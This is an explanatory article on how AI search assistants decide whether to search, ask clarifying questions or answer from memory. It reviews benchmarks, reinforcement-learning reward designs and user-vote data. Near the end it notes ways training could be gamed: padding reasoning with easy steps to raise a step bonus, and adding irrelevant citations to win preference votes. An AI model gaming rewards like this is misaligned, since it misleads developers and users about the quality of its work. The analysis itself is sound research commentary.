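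The rates in these studies can't show which failure is more common in everyday use. Walters and colleagues used real facts and ordinary search results, and found outdated answers in a few per cent of episodes. Zhu and colleagues measured what happens when an assistant can retrieve a tailored false document. That will be rare on most subjects, though less rare in a data void.

Fixing one of these problems could make the other worse. Telling Luna to distrust what it finds might stop it from repeating a false report, but might also make it more likely to stick with a chief executive it remembers from training. Telling it to trust recent pages over its memory would correct the PayPal answer, but would also make it more likely to believe a false page published yesterday. None of these studies tested the same instruction on both problems. Models did well on both when given the original source.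 With it, gemma accepted none of the outdated transfer claims, and GPT-5.4 got 91 of the supplier-style questions right. In both cases, though, the researchers had already found the source for the model.

Users can also spot an error from an outdated snippet more easily than one from a false document. In the Imperial study, most citations for the outdated answers led to a page with the correct information, so users could have found the mistake by clicking the link. Clicking doesn't help when a report relies on a false document, such as the joke article about eating rocks, because the cited page contains the same false claim.

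## Asking the user before searching

An assistant that cannot tell what a request means can ask the user. Someone who asks for the capital of Georgia can say in one word whether they mean the state or the country. But models seldom ask. In Xie and colleagues' study of over-searching, models answered most underspecified questions directly.

### From a vague request to a search

The remedy has four steps:

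1. The assistant notices that the request fits several purposes or answers.
2. It chooses a question that would separate them.
3. It rewrites the request to include the user's reply.
4. It searches for what the rewritten request describes.

*Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user types "best universities for AI" but wants a master's course in Europe. The assistant asks about the region, the user replies "Europe", and the request becomes "best universities in Europe for AI". The request still doesn't mention a master's course, because the assistant didn't ask about it.

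The hard part is choosing a question that the user can answer and whose answer shows which reading they meant. Asking whether the user wants a well-regarded course would not separate the readings, because everybody would say yes. Asking which research group the user hopes to join would probably not work either, because a user who knew that would have little need for the list.

The rewriting step can also introduce errors. If the user doesn't know the answer, the rewritten request should stay vague on that point instead of including a guess.

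### A puck sport that isn't ice hockey

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that first appeared in October 2025, contains 210 requests meant to need a clarifying question. Each describes a little-known thing using only features it shares with a famous one. One asks for a team sport in which the sides alternate between attack and defence, the attackers take turns to hit a projectile, often at more than 100 mph, and the defenders spread out to catch or block it in the air.

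The answer is hornussen, a Swiss game, although baseball also fits the question. The assistant isn't given the facts that distinguish the two. In hornussen, the hitter uses a long rod to strike a plastic puck, and 18 to 20 defenders with wooden boards stand on a fan-shaped field about 300 metres long. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o, has these facts and can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

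The paper prints a failed run in which the model asked whether the projectile was a ball and learned that it wasn't. It then asked whether it was a puck (yes), whether players hit it with sticks (yes) and whether they played on ice ("I don't know"). It ran three searches, one of them for a "hockey variant", and got only pages about hockey. It answered ice hockey, with a confidence of 75 out of 100.

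The early questions were good because they ruled out baseball. But the model settled on hockey and put its guess into a search query, much as Luna did with the user's guess about the Tannerholt Tables. It also overlooked the original request, which didn't fit ice hockey because players don't take turns hitting the puck.

If the assistant had asked one more question, whether the defenders block the puck with boards, the user would have said yes. The assistant could then have rewritten the request as "team sport where players take turns to hit a puck with a long rod and defenders block it with boards". A search for that would very likely have found hornussen.

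### What a reply is worth

Deng and colleagues tested 17 models. Each model could take up to ten actions per request, and each action was a search, a question or the final answer. They also tested eight of the models with search alone, with questions alone, and with the hidden facts supplied at the start. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | Search only | Questions only | Search and questions | Hidden facts supplied |
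|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 65.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 64.8 |

GPT-5 had the best result with both tools, at 13.7%. The models could mostly identify the right thing once they had the facts, but they rarely got those facts by asking.

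In these figures, none of the eight models did better with search and questions than with questions alone, a pattern the paper gives little attention. Claude and GLM lost about half their accuracy when they could also search, probably because they searched when they should have asked. Only 11% of Claude's actions were questions, and GLM asked almost none.

The researchers then made four models ask a minimum number of questions before answering 50 of the requests. GPT-5 answered 40% correctly when it asked about nine questions per request. The paper compares this with both 14%, from a run limited to five actions, and 20%, from a run limited to 20. The 20% is the fairer baseline because of its higher action limit. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8% to at most 18%. GPT-4o-mini asked between 11 and 17 questions per request and never got more than 6% right.

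These accuracy rates don't predict everyday performance well. Most people who describe a sport like the one above probably mean baseball, so guessing the famous candidate is usually sensible, but in this benchmark it is always wrong. The researchers also revised any request that at least two of three test models could answer without asking. The models were instructed not to ask the user to confirm a particular candidate, although most people would ask "Do you mean baseball?" and that question would have eliminated the wrong answer at once.

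The requests in Huang and colleagues' study are closer to ordinary ones. The researchers combined and tidied real requests to Baidu, the Chinese search engine, into 518 detailed requests, then removed details such as the period, place or criterion from each. Seven models were each used to ask the clarifying questions. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 Turbo played the user. It saw the detailed request, answered only what the model asked, and replied "unknown" if the detailed request didn't contain the answer. ERNIE also rewrote the vague request, without seeing the detailed one. WebDancer, a research agent, then searched and wrote the final answer.

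To score that answer, the researchers had earlier run WebDancer once on the detailed request and extracted the facts it found, each with a weight from 1 to 3 for importance. The score is the weighted share of these facts that reappear:

score = 100 × sum of (weight × credit) ÷ sum of weights

An answer gets a credit of 1 for each fact it fully covers, 0.5 for each it partly covers and 0 for each it misses. For example, if three facts have weights 3, 2 and 1, and the answer partly covers the first, misses the second and fully covers the third, its score is 100 × (1.5 + 0 + 1) ÷ 6, or about 42.

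The average score was 19.4 without a question to the user, between 22.5 and 26.5 after one question, depending on which model asked it, and between 26.2 and 28.3 after three. For most models, the median barely changed after one question, so a minority of requests accounted for most of the gain.

The gain also depended on which model judged the answers. With ERNIE as the judge, scores rose by 4.0 points when ERNIE asked the question and by 7.0 when GPT-5.2 asked it. When GPT or Claude judged the same answers, the gains were only 1.6 to 2.4 points. The study also did not test rewriting the vague request without asking a question. The rewriting model was instructed to make the request clearer and ready for retrieval, so better wording may explain part of the improvement.

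It is hard to say how much of the possible gain this is, because the paper doesn't report a second WebDancer run on the detailed request. Such a run would probably find different pages and score well below 100.

### Failing to notice, and noticing without asking

A missing detail can do more damage to a long report than to a short answer, because the agent may run a dozen searches in the wrong direction. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* measured this in deep research agents. The study first examined what people leave out, using two weeks of requests from three junior researchers, who rewrote each request until they got a satisfactory report. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version contained information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked the scope, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

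The researchers then removed details of these kinds from requests in three existing benchmarks and gave the original and edited requests to three agents. A language model scored each report against what the original request required. When all three kinds of detail were removed, scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark.

The share of citations that supported the agents' claims didn't change significantly. One full request asked about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with inhaled tranexamic acid. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the agent DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking the citations would not have shown that the report was about the wrong patients.

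Much of the drop was unavoidable, since no agent could have guessed the tonsillectomy. A better test is how the agents handled the missing information. The researchers classed each response by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The table gives the percentages for the vaguest requests, as ranges across the three benchmarks.

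| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0 | 12.6–51.0 | 48.0–87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools | 12.6–18.1 | 7.6–32.6 | 54.7–74.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–18.0 | 80.0–92.8 |

The most common fault almost everywhere was failing to notice that a request was vague. DR Tulu and Tongyi also hardly ever asked the user when they did notice, though DR Tulu had little reason to ask because it doesn't support follow-up messages. For the vaguest requests, the agents' search queries used fewer words from the request and more that appeared neither in the request nor in anything retrieved, which suggests that the agents filled in missing details from stored knowledge.

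Deng and colleagues found that in 70.5% of its failures, GPT-5 answered after asking few or no questions. They call this overconfidence, but their error analysis doesn't show whether GPT-5 missed the ambiguity or noticed it and guessed anyway. A developer may be able to fix the guessing just by telling the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a model can't follow that instruction if it doesn't notice the ambiguity.

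### Asking partway through a search

Some requests turn out to be ambiguous only after the assistant has searched. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese requests that take several steps to answer and contain 463 planted ambiguities. One request refers to a game by the studio Pathea that "won an award", but a search shows that two did, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. If the agent asks which one, the simulated user (Gemini 3 Flash) replies that the game won a bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards, which identifies *Sandrock*. An agent that picks *Portia* can still find a publisher in the next step, so that step doesn't reveal the mistake.

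The agent must get every step right, and a wrong answer ends the run. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, completed 43.1% of the requests with planted ambiguities and 71.4% of the versions without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 40.8% and 81.0%, respectively.

Tao and colleagues then compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous steps that nine models had all reached. On average, agents passed:

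- 93.4% of the steps where they searched and then asked
- 56.5% of those where they guessed after at most three searches
- 51.9% of those where they guessed after more than three searches

The researchers suggest that agents in the last group had often seen several candidates and kept searching when they should have asked. This is plausible, but harder steps would also lead to more searches and more errors, so the small gap between the two kinds of guessing is weak evidence for this explanation. A guess between two candidates would also be right about half the time by chance.

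Agents almost never asked before searching, so the study has too few cases to compare asking first with asking afterwards. For the Pathea request, a quick search first seems best, because the assistant needs to know the candidates before it can ask a useful question. For a request about the capital of Georgia, it can ask straight away which Georgia the user means.

Even the better models often failed to ask when they should have. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched and then asked at 55% of the ambiguous steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 31%. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max seldom detected that a question was needed and asked only 0.07 per request, though 95% of its questions were about the right point. Models detected factual mistakes more easily than descriptions that fitted several things, which matches the HopRefusalBench results.

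Agents were better at detecting ambiguous requests when the prompt reminded them that requests might be ambiguous. The average detection score across ten models, which penalises both missed ambiguities and needless questions, rose from 45.3 to 64.9 out of 100. The share of requests completed rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. The paper calls its ordinary prompt "neutral", but that prompt already told agents to ask when the search results couldn't identify a single answer. Without that instruction, they might have asked even less.

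### Questions that get no useful reply

Asking the user doesn't help if the question is poor. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the simulated user answered "unknown" to 60% to 70% of the first questions. Models were especially likely to ask about the region, which came up in 14% to 50% of their first questions. Questions only about the region were answered "unknown" 75% to 87% of the time.

The researchers treat asking about region as a waste of questions, but how often a model asked doesn't explain the final scores well. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about region most often and got the most "unknown" replies, yet it scored 25.9 after one question, while Kimi-K2 asked about region least often and scored 22.7.

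The "unknown" replies may also be misleading, because they mean only that the detailed request didn't mention a place. A real person looking for a driving test centre knows their city and would name it when asked. A stronger objection to asking for the user's location is that the assistant may already know it, or that it may not affect the answer.

On 50 requests sampled from Deng and colleagues' set, GPT-4o-mini asked 269 questions, of which 21.5% were useful by the paper's measure. GPT-5 asked 113, of which 38.1% were useful. Training a model simply to ask more questions could therefore make it more tiresome without making it more accurate.

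All these tests concern missing facts, such as which year or which award, so they provide little evidence about requests whose purpose is unclear from the wording. When the woman asked about problems with heat pumps, the assistant needed to ask whether she was thinking of buying one. A question about her region would have helped her little. The closest evidence comes from *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, where removing the user's preferences usually lowered scores less than removing the scope or a technical term. But those preferences were mostly stated criteria and comparisons, which are only part of a person's purpose.

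### What a question costs

A question delays the answer and gives the user some work. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the chance of a right answer and how much trouble a wrong one would cause. The assistant should ask if:

(chance of being right after asking − chance after guessing) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of the question

In Tao and colleagues' figures, asking the user instead of making a quick guess raises the chance of passing an ambiguous step by about 37 percentage points. A question is then worth asking if a wrong answer is at least 2.7 times as much trouble as replying. If only one question in three gets a usable reply, roughly the rate in the Baidu tests, a wrong answer has to be about eight times as much trouble. These are rough estimates that combine different studies and generously treat the full 37 points as the effect of asking.

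A deep research report easily meets either threshold, because the user may wait several minutes for it and then read several pages before noticing that it covers the wrong subject. A list of restaurants in the wrong style may not meet either, because the user can see the mistake at a glance and type "vegetarian", which tells the assistant as much as answering a question would have.

The assistant will also sometimes question people whose requests were clear. If it asks one needless question for every useful one, the threshold doubles. The number of questions also matters, because most people would give up long before the nine or so that GPT-5 needed to reach 40% on Deng and colleagues' requests.

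Some users can't answer a clarifying question because they don't know the technical term it asks for. This may be why the junior researchers often left such terms out. Instead of asking for the term, the assistant could search first and offer the candidates in plain words, since a user who doesn't know the name of a fungus may still know whether it traps worms.

### Stating an assumption or answering each reading

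An assistant can also choose one reading of an unclear request, state it, and answer without delay. The user can correct the assumption afterwards. But in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality in three of the four conditions than reports from agents that did not notice the request was unclear.

This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. The agents probably noticed the largest gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong, and the researchers suggest something similar. The scores also didn't count the benefit of the warning. A doctor who sees in the first line that a report wrongly assumes bleeding from the lungs can correct it immediately, when they might otherwise have read to the end. A fairer test would be to give people the same report with and without the stated assumption and count how many notice the mismatch.

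Answering each likely reading of a request works well when there are few readings and the answers are short. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, "Tbilisi, or Atlanta if you mean the American state" is better than a clarifying question, because it takes one line and the user doesn't have to reply.

Covering several interpretations of a request works less well for long reports. One request in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* was originally about how temperature affects the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap worms. When the researchers replaced the name with "a fungus", DR Tulu covered two different kinds of fungal structure, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. This is only one example, but the score fell because half of the report was about something the user hadn't asked for.

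The work also multiplies when a request takes several steps. A request with three ambiguities has eight possible paths if each ambiguity has two interpretations, and 27 if each has three. Stating an assumption at each step would keep the search manageable, but the user would have to check three assumptions at the end, so asking at the first ambiguity usually takes less work.

### Whether simulated users flatter the remedy

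Simulated users can make asking look more useful than it is. Tao and colleagues' simulated user always has a clue that settles the ambiguity and gives it as soon as the agent asks about the right point. In one request, the user calls the Netherlands the "Land of Hajimi", a nickname the researchers made up. If asked about this, the user replies "I misremembered" and gives the real nickname, the Land of Windmills, but people who misremember something usually can't correct it when asked.

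This user also helps when the agent asks the wrong question. It replies, "That is not the point I need to clarify", which suggests that some other point does need clarifying. The 93.4% pass rate after asking is therefore probably close to the best an agent could achieve with real people.

In other ways, the simulations make asking look less useful. The simulated user in the hornussen run didn't know whether the game was played on ice, because the hidden facts didn't mention the surface. Anyone who had watched the game would have said it is played on grass, and the model might then have dropped ice hockey. When Deng and colleagues let the simulated user reply in ordinary sentences, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 13.7% to 25.7%, though Claude Sonnet 4's hardly changed.

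Two people also answered 100 of the models' questions from the same hidden facts. Their agreement with GPT-4o was fairly good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for one person and 0.69 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This supports GPT-4o's use of the hidden facts, but the two people were playing the same restricted role rather than acting as users with needs of their own.

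The simulated users never get bored, close the window or change their minds halfway through. A company with a working assistant could measure these effects directly. When a request seems ambiguous, the assistant could ask a question in a random half of cases and, in the other half, answer immediately and state its assumption. The company could then count how many people in each group got what they wanted, how many had to rephrase the request, and how many left without replying.

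## Training a model when to search

A clarifying question helps when the user knows something that isn't on the web. On most other requests, the assistant has to decide, before seeing any results, whether to search or answer from stored knowledge. A developer can steer that decision with a line in the system prompt, as xAI did with Grok, or train the model to choose better. Training can cover cases that nobody thought to write a rule for, but the model learns whatever the training rewards, which may differ from what the developer wanted.

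### How well models choose now

The latest version of *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports August 2026 tests of four models on two sets of short factual questions. One set had 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, such as who heads a company now, so the models had to search. The other had 783 questions about settled facts, such as who ran the company in a given year. The models could search up to twice, and the prompt didn't mention searching.

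The table shows the results for the answers that had changed. For the last column, Kale had a program search Google for every question and give the model a summary of the top two results, instead of letting the model choose whether to search.

| Model | Searched (%) | Correct (%) | Correct with the automatic search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0 | 60.8 | 85.3 |
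| GPT-5 | 92.1 | 71.4 | 90.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9 | 66.2 | 88.1 |

The models skipped between 6% and 12% of the searches they needed, and got all of those questions wrong. The skipped searches explain only part of the gap between the last two columns. Even if every one had led to a right answer, GPT-5-mini would have reached about 81% and Sonnet about 72%. The rest of the gap must come from how the models searched or from the makers' search tools, and the comparison can't separate these two causes.

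Two annotators sorted a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search. For the changed facts, they blamed a poor search query in 39% to 47% of cases, depending on the model, and poor sources in 40% to 53%. Misreading good evidence was much rarer. (GPT-5's three shares add up to 107%, so at least one is wrong.) In an example from the settled facts, a model was asked who led the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016. It was right to search, but it searched for "OKF CEO" without the year and named a later chief executive.

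Searching also improved accuracy on the settled facts, from 52.3% to 84.6% for GPT-5-mini and from 75.5% to 90.7% for GPT-5. A fact can be older than a model's training data and still be too obscure for the model to remember, so a fact's age is a poor guide to whether the model needs to search.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested models on 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about settled general knowledge that the models almost always knew, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half came from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 general ones, so some products judge well when to search if the questions are this clear-cut.

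Part of that success came from how the questions were worded. The two models searched 98% to 99% of the time when a news question contained a year or a word such as "recent". Without such a cue, GPT-5 mini searched 82% of the time and Grok 77%. People often leave these words out because it is obvious to them that they mean now. The study is small, with one run per question, and faults in the test program made the results for Gemini and Claude unusable.

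### Knowing and acting

To choose well when to search, a model needs to estimate, at least roughly, when its stored knowledge is unreliable. Kale had the models rate their confidence on the settled facts from 0 to 1, and used expected calibration error to measure how well it matched their accuracy. This measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and the share correct in each group. The error was 0.08 to 0.14 without search, which is fairly good, and 0.17 to 0.27 with search.

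The figures don't fit Kale's conclusion that search makes models overconfident. If GPT-5 had claimed complete certainty about every answer, its calibration error would have equalled its share of wrong answers, 0.093. The reported error is 0.17. Either GPT-5 was also underconfident about many right answers, or the calculation used a different set of answers. The other three models' figures have the same problem.

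A model can also report that it lacks information without searching for it. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, although it got 38 of those 39 right. On 90 of the other 152, it chose "Not enough information to answer" without searching. The system prompt may have made it too reluctant to search by telling it to do so only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know, but these questions were about both.

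*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found a mismatch between the confidence language models stated and how they acted in games with hidden information. It cites concurrent research that found the same kind of mismatch more widely, with models' actions, including their tool calls, often contradicting the confidence they had stated separately. A developer therefore can't assume that better-calibrated confidence will lead to better decisions about searching, and has to train the decision itself.

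### A reward for the right answer

Developers can train that decision through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, gave an early and much-copied recipe for search. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model receives a question and reasons about it in writing.
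2. If it finds that it lacks a fact, it writes a search query between two markers.
3. A program detects the markers, runs the search and inserts the top three passages into the text.
4. The model reasons again, then searches again or gives a final answer. There is a limit on the number of turns.
5. The program compares the final answer with a reference answer.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the model, and the next round begins.

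The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 if it doesn't. The quality of the reasoning and the number of searches don't count. Training then maximises:

average reward − β × distance from the original model

The second term discourages the model from drifting too far from how it wrote before training, and β sets how strongly.

The text of each attempt is a mixture, because the model wrote some of it and the search tool supplied the rest. Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved text out of the loss, the quantity that determines how the model changes. Apart from a cap on the size of each change, every token contributes:

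I × A × (new probability ÷ old probability)

A, the advantage, is positive if the attempt went better than expected and negative if it went worse. The ratio is the token's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the version that made the attempt. I is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a retrieved one, so retrieved tokens contribute nothing.

Without this mask, a success after reading a passage about Claude Shannon would train the model to produce that passage. A failure would make it less likely to produce the passage's words, even if they were accurate and the mistake came later. Neither change would teach the model what to search for. With the mask, the model still reads the passages, and training still changes what it writes after them. In a direct comparison, the average score over seven sets of questions was 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without.

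A version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 43.1% after it was trained with a tool for searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One fixed search per question gave 30.4%, and the same kind of training without a search tool gave 27.6%. So a reward for the answer alone taught the model to search usefully. The model also searched more often as training went on.

### What the reward does to needless searches

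An invented example shows why this reward does little to stop needless searches. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of giving Shannon's birth date correctly, with or without a search. Its chance of correctly naming a company's current chief executive is 30% from stored knowledge and 80% after one search. The table gives the average reward for each choice when the developer also subtracts a penalty for every search.

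| Cost per search | Birth date, no search | Birth date, search | Chief executive, no search | Chief executive, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Without a penalty for searching, the model earns the same expected reward whether or not it searches for the birth date, so training would not discourage a model that already tends to search. If ten searches raised its chance of being right from 98% to 98.1%, it would earn more by running all ten. With a penalty of 0.05, the model does better to give the birth date without searching, but searching for the chief executive is still well worth it. At 0.60, the model earns more by guessing the chief executive, even though it will be wrong 70% of the time.

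As with a clarifying question, a search pays off only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than it costs.

No single search penalty suits every request. With a penalty of 0.05, the model would skip a search that raised its chance of giving the right dose of a medicine from 90% to 94%, though most patients would want it to search. A developer could make the penalty depend on how much harm a mistake would do, but the grading program would then have to estimate that harm for each question as well as grade the answer.

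### Scoring each step

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores each decision about whether to search. The model has to write its work as separate steps, each of which either uses a search or relies on stored knowledge. During training, other language models check every step.

The program checks a search by asking the model the search query as a question, with no search tool. If the model's answer matches the conclusion it reached after searching, the search was unnecessary. If the model took a step without searching, a language model checks that step for errors of fact or logic, and a step with an error counts as a missing search.

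The reward, with the weights from the main experiments, is:

0.8 × A + 0.2 × F + 0.4 × A × F × (sound steps ÷ all steps)

Here A is 1 if the final answer is correct, and F is 1 if the attempt follows the required format. Suppose two attempts are both correct and in the right format. One takes four steps, two of them needless searches, and gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The other takes two sound steps and gets 1.4. A wrong answer in the right format gets only 0.2, however few searches it took. Even an attempt in which every step is a needless search gets 1.0 if the answer is right, so avoiding a search does not raise the reward if it makes the answer wrong.

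The table compares four versions of the reward on the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B. It shows needless searches as a percentage of the steps with a search, and missing searches as a percentage of the steps without one.

| What the reward included | Correct answers (%) | Needless searches (%) | Missing searches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Plus needless searches | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
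| Plus missing searches | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Plus both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

When the reward counted only needless searches, the model searched less in general. Missing searches rose by five points and accuracy fell slightly, a mild version of what happens in the invented example at a cost of 0.60. Scoring only missing searches helped far more. Adding the check for needless searches then raised accuracy by less than a point and more than doubled the rate of missing searches.

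By these measures, missing searches were the bigger problem from the start. The paper's abstract reports a fall in needless searches from over 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% comes from models in earlier work. The comparable model without the step scores, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, had a rate of 5.2%. With the scores, its rate of missing searches fell from 43.3% to 32.6%, so about a third of the steps that relied on stored knowledge still contained an error.

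Some of those errors may have nothing to do with searching. A slip in logic counts as a missing search even if no page would have prevented it. The check for needless searches also counts a search that confirms an uncertain memory as waste, though someone asking about a medicine might want that confirmation. Because the bonus depends on the share of sound steps, a model could in principle raise it by padding its work with easy, correct steps.

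*MetaRAG* (2026) judges each step by the model's belief about whether it can already answer. A belief score above a set margin means the model is confident it can answer, and a score below minus the margin means it is confident it can't. The step earns credit if the model answers in the first case or searches in the second. Answering despite a belief that more evidence is needed counts as searching too little. Some of the snippet-only answers about footballers' clubs fit that description, but only if the model doubted them. This kind of credit would suit Mistral Small, which seemed to notice gaps in its knowledge without filling them. It doesn't discourage confident mistakes, such as naming an outdated chief executive, because a model that believes its answer earns credit for giving it. Only a separate reward for correct answers could discourage those mistakes.

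### The user's purpose

None of these three methods trains a model to work out what the user wants to know. Search-R1 rewards answers that match a reference answer, HiPRAG also rewards sound steps, and MetaRAG also rewards consistency between the model's beliefs and its actions. The first two train on public collections of questions with reference answers, so the wording of each question hardly differs from its purpose.

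HiPRAG's step check would have counted Grok's search for Musk's posts on Israel and Palestine as necessary, although the user hadn't asked about Musk. The check tests whether the model could have answered its own search query from stored knowledge, and Grok could hardly have known what Musk had posted that week. The step bonus also requires a correct final answer, but a question about Grok's own opinion has no reference answer to compare with.

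A reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else also gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so only a guess has a chance of earning the point. Training with this reward could therefore make a model less willing to abstain, as Kirichenko and colleagues suspect happened to the reasoning models they tested.

Training an assistant to serve the purpose behind a request would need requests with a hidden purpose and a score for how well the answer serves it. The heat-pump request could come with a note, visible to the scoring model but not to the assistant, that the user is deciding whether to buy one. Other copies of the same request would need different notes, such as one about the surveyor compiling faults. Otherwise the assistant would learn to treat every question about problems as a question about buying. The simulated users in the tests of clarifying questions already have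 hidden facts of this kind, so much of what this training needs already exists.

### What users' votes would reward

Reward could also come from people's own judgements, which do reflect purpose because the person who typed the request knows what it was for. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected such judgements for *Search Arena* from March to May 2025. Visitors to a public website typed a request, saw answers from two unnamed assistants with web search, and could vote for the better one. The collection has 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the requests were simple factual look-ups.

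The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates how features of an answer relate to its chance of winning a vote. Longer answers and answers with more citations did better. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In both cases, an advantage of one unit on the study's scale would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

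Voters therefore seem to have responded to the presence of citations without checking them. However, the analysis is correlational, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits. Votes are also noisy. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some disagreement is expected because the experts had to guess the user's purpose.

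Miroyan and colleagues did not train a model on these votes, so the effects described here are inferred. Developers commonly train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. If that model learned the pattern in these votes, an assistant could raise its score by adding citations, whether or not they supported its claims. The easiest way to get more citations is to retrieve more pages, so the reward would encourage more searching, which a cost per search is meant to discourage. Voters also slightly favoured answers that cited social media and community sites, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. An assistant that learned this preference might rely more on social media and community sites, which is where the advice to put glue on pizza came from.

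User votes might not discourage needless searches either. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on a general chat site where visitors didn't expect web results, and hid the citations. Visitors were indifferent overall, with 143 of 544 votes favouring the version with search, 156 favouring the one without, and the rest ties.

A developer could combine votes with a check that each citation supports its claim. Miroyan and colleagues suggest something similar for automated tests of new models. This check would remove the reward for irrelevant citations, but it would not lower the score of the heat-pump answer, whose citations were all accurate.
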